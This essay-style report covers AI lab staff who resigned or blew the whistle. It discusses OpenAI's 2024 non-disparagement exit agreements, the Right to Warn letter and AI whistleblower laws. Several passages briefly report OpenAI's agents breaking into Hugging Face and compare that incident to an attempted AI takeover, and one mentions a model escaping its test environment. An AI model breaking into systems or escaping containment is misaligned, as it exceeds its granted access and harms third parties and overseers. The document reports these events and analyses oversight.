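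In this case, a formal internal complaint produced no result, while public resignations followed by a staff protest got an answer in under two weeks. The order of events fits Wiblin's account well. However, the spokesperson said only that Google had changed the terms "recently", so the change may have come before the interview. The concession was also small. Google gave up a restriction that it says it doesn't enforce, and both resignations were about military contracts, which the company did not offer to end.

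In their interview, Wiblin described Shah as unenthusiastic about labs making firm safety commitments in response to public or political pressure. A firm commitment can tie engineers to a measure that turns out not to work. A former OpenAI employee who left partly out of distrust of its leaders admitted in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of this person's own, had been mostly for show. Outsiders who can't tell useful measures from empty ones may waste their influence on empty ones, and insiders evidently make the same mistake.

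### Competition, accidents and governments

Some observers doubt that either route makes much difference. Luisa Rodriguez, a colleague of Wiblin's at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that competition is too strong for companies to act in the public's interest. Her main example is OpenAI's Astra, a model that is alarmingly good at hacking. OpenAI took the rare step of pausing its biggest training project, then released Astra anyway, although tests couldn't prove that it was safe. If she is right, a lab will make concessions on contracts and wording, where rivals gain nothing from them, but not on launches.

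Accidents may do more than arguments to change how labs behave. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) reported that OpenAI then brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood, to examine what had happened. Wiblin expects that slowing the race meaningfully will probably take another shock at least as bad, but that what people do then will depend on the ideas already available. An accident can prompt a lab to act without determining which remedy it picks, and critics and safety staff may have more influence over that choice. The supporter who credited the three dismissed OpenAI researchers with a central role in the investigation was claiming this kind of influence for them.

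Governments can also do things that no employee can. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The nonprofit refuses to be killed* (2025), two state attorneys general blocked OpenAI's plan to sideline its nonprofit board, and the company had to accept 20 requirements. Former employees may have helped to inform or persuade such officials, but the officials had the legal power and might have used it without that help.

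### Warnings as advertising, and claims that are hard to test

A more hostile doubt is that warnings help the labs. Sceptics made this charge within days of Coxon's resignation, as Ough reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026). They argued that frightening claims excite investors and lead to regulation, which the big labs can shape so that newcomers cannot afford to compete. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op". Parker Thayer, a researcher, found that people who fear extinction from AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes, and said they belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Two of the funders he named, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are Anthropic investors who say they invested to help steer the company.

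Thayer's evidence is weak because people who already believe that AI may kill everyone would share a post like Coxon's whether or not anyone had organised them, and would tend to accept money from the same few donors. The accusers have interests too. Musk owns a rival lab, and Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which sells the chips, when he accused Anthropic and Amodei of fearmongering in 2025, according to Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* (2026).

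The charge about regulation deserves more attention because Anthropic did try to write the rules for its own industry. But the draft Wiblin describes would have made it harder for governments to stop a lab and freed labs from duties under state law. A company that wanted to burden newcomers with expensive rules would have had little reason to ask for that.

A warning given in good faith could also speed up the race. A government that hears a rival is close to superintelligence may try to get there first, and an investor may decide to fund the attempt. Coxon describes fear having this effect inside Anthropic. Nobody has measured how often warnings speed up development and how often they make people more careful.

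Finally, sceptics object that nobody can test claims about extinction. In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz expected some people to declare all such warnings discredited if 2027 passed quietly. He thought forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, but only about as much as the pollster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in a certain period, another gives 0.1 percent, and a listener finds them equally believable. If no catastrophe occurs, the first had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. The listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If the first had given a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, it should fall to about 23 percent.

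The sceptics have a point, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers a whole decade. If he meant a figure close to 10, ten quiet years would barely count against him. They also wouldn't do much to support someone who had called the risk negligible. Repeated warnings are easier to check, because a forecaster who gives 10 percent for every year should have only about 26 percent confidence in that forecast after ten quiet years.

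It is more useful to test the steps that are supposed to lead to a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Investigators can look for both signs in the next incident.

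### Where these views part

Six questions divide the people who left, the people who stayed and the people who doubt them both.

1. **Can people who leave force a concession?** Wiblin would say yes, with help from the colleagues they leave behind. A sceptic would credit whatever accident or official action came at the same time. Disputes over contracts are a good test, because a lab rarely has an accident that makes it rewrite its employment terms.

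2. **Does the concession last?** A new executive can drop a promise not to enforce a clause, but can't easily put a deleted clause back into a signed contract. A commitment about safety shows its worth only when it becomes expensive to keep.

3. **Does pressure reach decisions about models?** Changing a contract costs a lab very little, while delaying a launch can cost it customers and its lead. Evidence of influence here would be a model that a lab held back, changed or tested for longer because of what staff or former staff had said.

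4. **Do forecasts restrain labs or accelerate them?** The same forecast can lead a senator to draft a limit and an investor to fund a faster lab. What matters is who acted on it, and how.

5. **What can insiders win?** Shlegeris and Shah disagree about how much a small group can do without getting in anyone's way. The most telling victories would be measures that did inconvenience other teams and survived.

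6. **What does leaving cost?** The person who leaves gives up pay and access. The lab may lose someone who would have objected to its next bad decision, and the colleagues who share her doubts lose an ally. How large that loss is depends on who takes her job, which outsiders seldom find out.

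## The fight over OpenAI's exit agreements

From 2019 until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped both the requirement and the threat within six days of a news report about them. This is the best-documented case of former employees winning a concession from a lab, although a journalist and the company's current staff also played a large part.

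### What people had to sign

Staff had a lot of money at stake. According to Business Insider, OpenAI paid a base salary of $300,000 and granted about $500,000 a year in profit participation units, a form of equity. An employee who left after two years of vesting at that rate would have about $1 million in equity at its original value. Her salary over the same period would total $600,000, much of it already spent or paid in tax.

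The documents that came with the units required anyone who left to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Many companies ask for such a release, which is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. An employee who noticed this requirement when she joined would have had little reason to worry about it.

The leaked exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee went much further. The release began as a promise not to sue, covering claims over discrimination, unpaid bonuses, wrongful dismissal and whistleblowing under federal or state law, among many others. She could still report the company to a government agency, but she waived any money she might receive as a result.

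She then promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about the company's officers, employees, investors and lawyers. It had no end date, and OpenAI promised nothing similar in return. The exceptions were for court orders, legal duties and activity that American labour law protects, such as employees acting together over their working conditions. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described this as a lifelong ban on criticism. The wording is slightly narrower than that, but few people would risk their savings by relying on the difference.

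The same clause barred her from interfering with OpenAI's relationship with current or prospective employees. A former researcher who urged recruits to turn the company down might therefore have broken the agreement even if everything she told them was fair. Another clause extended confidentiality well beyond trade secrets, to forecasts, policies, staffing and even "philosophies". A former employee would have struggled to explain how OpenAI's attitude to risk had changed without mentioning one of these.

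She also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told anyone else. The secrecy made the ban on criticism much more useful to OpenAI, because outsiders had no way of knowing about it and could reasonably conclude that former employees who stayed silent had little to complain about.

In exchange, she kept her vested units and got nothing else. If OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, it could take the units back and recover its legal fees. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco. She would have lost her equity by refusing to sign, but even after signing she could still lose it for speaking.

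In practice she also had less than 60 days, because the release became void if she did not sign it within seven. In that week she had to read a dense legal contract and confirm that she had either hired a lawyer or chosen not to. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book", according to a second Vox report by Piper. Most former employees gave in and signed.

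### How OpenAI could reach earned equity

Employees held their units through holding companies that OpenAI controlled. The agreement governing one of these companies, Aestas, LLC (2023), set out what could happen to a former employee's stake.

If she did not sign a release within 60 days, her units fell to zero, effective from the day she left. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide after she had joined what she would have to sign. The agreement prevented the release from taking away a few specific rights, such as her right to have the company cover certain legal costs, but it did not protect her right to criticise OpenAI.

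A departing employee who signed a release could still lose her stake. The holding company could remove a member if it decided in good faith that her staying would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and it could then cancel all her units. Vox described this power as applying to anyone OpenAI dismissed, but the Aestas agreement requires one of several grounds. Even so, a company could easily argue that a prominent critic was bad for its interests.

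OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time, for cash equal to the fair market value of her stake. She would lose nothing on the day of the sale. But if the company's value then doubled, she would miss a gain as large as the payment, which is a serious penalty at a company growing so fast.

The power to stop people selling their units may have been the most effective. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell units on a stock exchange, and they needed consent to transfer them to anyone else. In practice they had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organised or approved. One such sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The manager of the holding company decided who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price. A former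 employee shut out of every tender offer would own valuable units but have no practical way to turn them into cash.

OpenAI used this threat at least once. A former employee declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. Vox reported that the company then stopped warning him that it might cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers.

### Would the threats have held up?

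Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". She was comparing OpenAI with other employers, not predicting how a court would rule.

There were good reasons to doubt that the agreement was enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only units they had already earned. It could have answered that their right to the units was always conditional, because they had agreed when they joined to sign a release. But they had agreed to "a general release of claims", which most people would understand as a promise not to sue. If OpenAI could add any term it liked to that release, including a lifelong ban on criticism, then employees had in effect agreed to terms they hadn't seen, and courts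 are often unwilling to enforce such agreements. The bar on selling would probably have been harder to challenge, since the Aestas agreement explicitly let the manager decide who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, so there was no cancellation for a court to rule on.

The threat could work even if it was legally weak. Suppose a lawyer tells someone with $1 million in units that she would have an 80 percent chance of keeping them if she refused to sign. Refusing would still mean an expected loss of $200,000, plus legal fees and perhaps years of waiting. If she signs, she loses only the freedom to criticise a former employer, which she may not have planned to use. She would have to care a great deal about being able to speak to refuse.

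### The refusal and the leaks

Kokotajlo did refuse. After the LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that funders compensate him, he estimated that the equity he gave up was worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When asked what that meant, he confirmed that he had given up $85 for every $15 the family had left. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, but he took on no new obligations when he left.

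He said he refused because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he did not yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was unsure the sacrifice had been worth it, and others in the discussion wondered whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. One commenter, who had signed several ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, defended those but thought people bound by secret non-disparagement agreements should not hold positions where others might take their silence as approval.

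On 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their resignations, Piper published her first report in Vox. She had seen the exit agreement and described the ban on criticism and the secrecy around it. OpenAI did not comment until after publication, when a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

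Altman apologised the next day. He agreed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it and he had not known it was there. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. In the part of his statement quoted in simeon_c's discussion, he also said that a team had been correcting the standard papers for about a month and that anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him.

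On 22 May, Vox published several of the documents and named the executives who had signed them. Altman's signature appeared three times on the Aestas agreement of April 2023. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the exit letter telling people to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release had a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He said his team had caught it about a month earlier and the delay was his fault.

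Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know, but they are stronger evidence against Kwon. The letter with Kwon's signature is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. The clause in the document Altman signed comes about 50 pages into a contract full of tax and transfer rules, which a chief executive may well sign without reading. Even so, it is hard to believe that nobody at the top of OpenAI knew how the company had been keeping former staff quiet.

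Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how far he was involved in them (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief by 12 former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. His declaration alone doesn't establish that Altman lied, though neither fact makes the accusation false.

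### What OpenAI gave up

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, Bloomberg reported. The next day, OpenAI sent a memo to its former employees. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that the company promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed a release. The company also said it would not enforce the bans on criticism or on soliciting its staff and business contacts. Former employee Andrew Carr posted the full memo online, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024).

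Some restrictions survived, as the table shows.

| Restriction | OpenAI's position in late May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Promised not to do it |
| Ban on criticism | Dropped it from standard exit papers and released former staff, except where the promise was mutual |
| Ban on soliciting staff and business contacts | Promised not to enforce it |
| Shutting people out of share sales | Said it expected former staff to go on selling at the same price, but made no firm promise |
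| Buying people out at fair market value | Announced no change |
| Confidentiality | Announced no change |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees. Those left out had agreements in which OpenAI also promised not to criticise them. The standard release contained no such promise, so these people had presumably negotiated for it, and those with the leverage to do so were probably senior. The exception for mutual agreements could therefore matter more than its size suggests, because the people it covered may have had some of the most important things to say.

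Outsiders also had trouble checking whom the company had released. A LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed that they were free to speak. It borrowed an idea from some internet companies, which would state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data, and would delete the statement if they did. Former employees could similarly announce that no agreement stopped them from criticising OpenAI. Readers could then suspect that those who stayed silent were still bound, although some people would stay silent because they did not want to get involved.

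OpenAI closed the gap over share sales sooner, saying in June 2024 that it would treat current and former employees alike in future tender offers. Former employees still had to trust the company to keep its word, because they could not sell without its cooperation.

### Who forced the change

OpenAI's executives gave their critics little credit. They said a team had found the problem in April and was already rewriting the papers when Piper's story came out. This may be true, in which case people leaving later in 2024 might have received better terms without any publicity.

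That explanation is much weaker for the release of people who had already signed. On 18 May, Altman was still asking anyone who was worried to contact him, so a former employee would have had to approach the chief executive about an agreement she was not supposed to mention. Five days later, OpenAI wrote to former staff and released most of them without their having to ask. The leaked signatures and the staff meeting came between those two offers. If the company had planned a general release all along, it had no obvious reason to make the narrower offer first.

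Several people contributed to this result, and none of them could easily have achieved it alone. Reporters could name Kokotajlo as someone who had given up a fortune rather than sign the release. Because he hadn't signed, its secrecy clause did not apply to him, and he could say publicly that he had refused. His departure may also have prompted OpenAI's legal department to reread its forms, since he left in April, at about the time Kwon's team says it noticed the provision. But no document connects the two events, other former employees were also objecting to the papers that spring, and Kokotajlo had not publicly demanded a new policy.

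The people who leaked documents took a different risk, since any of them who had signed the release could have lost their units for showing it to a reporter. Without the hundreds of pages they provided, OpenAI might have dismissed the clause as an old one that nobody had noticed or used. The emails about seven-day deadlines showed that staff were using it, and the signatures made it awkward for executives to claim they hadn't known.

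Piper had never worked at OpenAI, but she was essential because former employees who had signed could not safely compare their contracts with one another. She could collect their accounts, protect their identities and keep asking the company the same questions until it gave an answer others could hold it to. The spokesperson's reply to her contained the company's first public promise not to cancel equity.

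Current employees applied the final pressure. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and Bloomberg reported that staff had been raising concerns since the first story. They had a direct stake because each would be handed the same papers on leaving. They questioned Altman at a meeting the day before the memo went out. This fits Wiblin's view that outside criticism works mainly through people who still work at the company.

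OpenAI had other reasons to settle quickly. Sutskever and Leike had just left, and the company had disbanded their team. The actress Scarlett Johansson had also accused it of copying her voice for ChatGPT. With that many problems in one week, OpenAI may have given way on something it would otherwise have fought over. It also gave up little, because by its own account it had never taken anyone's units and was losing only the option to do so.

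I think former employees forced this concession, with help, and that it would have been smaller and come later without them. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The demand was simple, outsiders could read the contract, and the staff who had to push for the change stood to benefit personally. Few of those conditions hold when a former employee asks a lab to delay a model. The wider complaint also remained unresolved, because former employees could now criticise OpenAI but still could not reveal most of what they knew. The Right to Warn letter addressed that problem less than two weeks later.

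### Exit terms at other labs, and in 2026

When the story broke, Piper said on Twitter that the other leading labs had no similar policy. She seems to have been right that none of them threatened vested equity, but at least one other lab had also stopped people from criticising it. In mid-2024 a LessWrong contributor, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company and to keep the promise secret.

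Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that July. He said that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had started removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that people who had signed the terms could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. If his date is right, Anthropic started removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted the change.

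Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's, because someone who refused to sign would lose a severance payment, not compensation she had already earned. The effect on public knowledge was much the same, though, because outsiders might hear nothing from a former employee of either company and never learn that it had paid for or demanded her silence.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a lifetime ban on criticism. In one respect, this ban was harder to escape than OpenAI's, because it was part of the employment contract. Staff had accepted it before they knew what they might want to criticise, so they could not refuse it on leaving, the way Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms. Google made concessions, but existing contracts still contained the clause in early November.

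Coxon's resignation that September illustrates how the cost of leaving has changed. He lost money because he left early, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose it because he would not promise to keep quiet. Coxon kept his OpenAI equity while publicly attacking the race between the labs, as one would expect if the company was honouring its 2024 promise. The equity he gave up at Anthropic was unvested. The waiting period there was six months, according to Axios, compared with a year at OpenAI under the 2023 Aestas agreement.

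## The Right to Warn letter and whistleblower protection since

OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 left its confidentiality terms in place. On 4 June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked every frontier lab to let staff reveal more. It called for standing commitments, because a lab that makes concessions during a scandal can withdraw them once reporters lose interest. Legislators have since met more of the letter's demands than the labs have, though often for reasons that had little to do with it.

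### The signatories and their four demands

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, of whom four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign under his own name.

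The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google a year earlier to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Their support made it harder to dismiss the signatories as a few unhappy employees, but none of them had worked at OpenAI, so they could not confirm what had happened there.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

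1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk. It will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff take concerns about its technology to the public as well as to those three bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
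4. It will not retaliate against current and former staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The wording on vested benefits covers stopping a critic from selling her shares as well as cancelling them, since both hinder a benefit she has earned. The signatories also wanted a "verifiably" anonymous system, meaning one whose anonymity staff could check. With a hotline run by the company, callers have to trust the company not to trace them.

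The fourth principle was the most controversial. It held that staff should remain free to take concerns public until their lab had an adequate process for raising them anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a process first once it existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

Suppose an engineer learns that her lab released a model after it failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. If the lab has the anonymous process, she reports the failure through it and goes to a newspaper only if that doesn't work. Even then, she should reveal that the model failed without publishing the questions that produced dangerous answers. If the lab has no such process, she can go to the newspaper straight away.

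The signatories of the Right to Warn letter did not specify how long an employee should wait before going public, or who would decide that the reporting process had failed. If she reports that a release was unsafe and the board investigates and concludes that it was safe, she may think the process has failed while the board thinks it has worked. The letter's principle on public disclosure would protect her only if someone other than the company could settle that disagreement.

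### OpenAI's answer and the objection about trust

OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, but The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. OpenAI had announced the committee the week before, when it also said it was training its next frontier model, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. An employee who told the committee that Altman was rushing that model would have been complaining to a group that included him. He left the committee in September 2024. The hotline partly met the demand for anonymity, but a company hotline does not replace a route to regulators or an independent organisation.

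Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who had warned that leaks could be dangerous, also thought the fourth principle would damage trust between colleagues. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if any of those staff might later publish what they had heard. Safety staff would then learn about launches later and have less chance to change them. This is a serious objection for anyone who believes in persuading labs from the inside, which depends on access to such meetings.

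This argument is strongest against a right to publish whenever an employee feels morally obliged to. The signatories did not ask for that right, but because they left "failed" undefined, a product manager could reasonably fear that their principle would amount to one in practice.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive already protected some public disclosures of confidential information. Under the directive, someone who reports a breach of certain EU laws to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. The protection extends to revealing trade secrets if she meets the directive's conditions and the disclosure is necessary to expose the breach. The letter's fourth principle would have gone further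 by covering risks that broke no law, but it set no deadline after which employees could go public.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Washington Post reported on the complaint in July 2024, after Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the whistleblowers' letter with the paper. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up government whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every agreement that contained confidentiality terms, and to fine the company for each improper one.

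People worried about dangerous AI could complain to the SEC about the contracts because an SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that it had made departing staff waive their whistleblower rewards.

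The exit papers that Vox published support the allegation about rewards. They support the allegation about consent less strongly, because they let departing staff contact a government agency. But the complaint also covered other agreements.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No SEC penalty against the company over these agreements has become public. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm KKC, says the firm represented anonymous whistleblowers who had broken agreements without knowing that the agreements were illegal, or had turned down vested equity to be free to speak. KKC is an advocate for whistleblowers and makes its living from such cases.

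Even a successful complaint would have done little for someone worried about an unsafe model. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the complaint, helps AI employees only when they report breaches of securities law, such as a false claim to investors about the technology. That route became more useful to Anthropic's staff in November 2026, when the company sold shares to the public. If the company misled its new shareholders about a model's safety, an employee could report that to the SEC as possible fraud. The employee would have no such case if the company described the danger honestly and released the model anyway.

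### Congress takes up the complaint

On 1 August 2024, Grassley wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's current employment, severance and confidentiality agreements to check whether they had changed. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman how the company protected staff who raised concerns and how it handled conflicts of interest. By then, Altman had posted that he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

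Letters like these have no legal force on their own, but they got two legislators, Grassley and Trahan, interested in the problem, and both later wrote bills about it.

On 17 September 2024, a Senate judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; and former staff of Google and Meta. Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said he resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI.

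His testimony about security was the kind of evidence the Right to Warn signatories wanted the public to have. It was specific, it concerned something he had seen, and a senator could ask OpenAI whether it was true. When he testified, no federal law protected AI employees who reported a danger to the public.

In May 2025 Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill to provide that protection, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

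The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to deal properly with a specific danger to the public. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, only to act in good faith. This would address the letter's main complaint about existing law.

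Under Grassley's bill, the danger must be "substantial and specific". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal law has used that test for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe. The paper applies the test to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body. She would have had a good case under Grassley's bill, because she could have named the model, the weakness and the likely harm. A general belief that AI will end in disaster probably wouldn't qualify.

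The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers had an arbitration clause. When arbitrators hear a dispute in private, the public learns nothing from the case about the warning that led to it.

The bill has support from both parties, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in a dispute over Iran and military spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own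 bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block.

The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses, so Grassley will no longer be in the majority. Coons and the other Democratic sponsors could reintroduce the bill. Its failure so far doesn't suggest that many legislators oppose it, but even an uncontroversial bill can take years to pass.

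### What a whistleblower can rely on now

In the meantime, protection depends on where someone works, what their job is and what they want to report. The table compares the main laws with Grassley's bill.

| Law, and its status in late 2026 | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
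| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under conditions, the public |
| New York's labour law, in force | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
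| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a substantial and specific danger | The company, federal authorities or Congress |

#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls it the leading American law of this kind. But it is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualified and weakened the safeguards.

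Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but an engineer who trains the models might not, even if she noticed the danger first, because managing it isn't her job. The definition also leaves out contractors and doesn't mention former employees.

The danger has to be very large as well. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a tester reported that a model's advice could push a few vulnerable users towards suicide, the danger would be serious but probably not catastrophic under this definition.

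She would have a stronger claim if the company had also broken the law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that skips a test it promised to run may be in breach. Even the engineer who trains models could report that, because an older California law protects employees who tell the authorities about illegal conduct. The more a lab commits to in its framework, the more its staff can safely report, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

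In a dispute over retaliation, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A case at OpenAI shows why this matters. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee who had to prove everything would often lose because the company holds the records.

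SB 53 also requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights and to provide an anonymous way to report, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. The largest developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. This turns part of the letter's second principle into law, because directors must now be told about concerns that a manager might have preferred to suppress. But the channel belongs to the company, and staff still have to trust that it is anonymous.

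#### Europe

The EU's rules protect many more people. Former employees, contractors and job applicants can qualify if they learned of the breach through work, and they can go to the authorities without telling the company first. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. This is close to the channel to regulators that the signatories wanted, but legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act did not begin until August 2026.

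These rules do not cover dangers that break no law. This gap has narrowed since 2024, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Someone who believes a lab has skipped this work can report a breach. But someone who considers a model too dangerous even though the lab did everything the Act requires may have no breach to report.

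Location is also a difficulty. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, and most staff at the other two labs work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but she would struggle to use European law to get her job back.

#### New York

New York already protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

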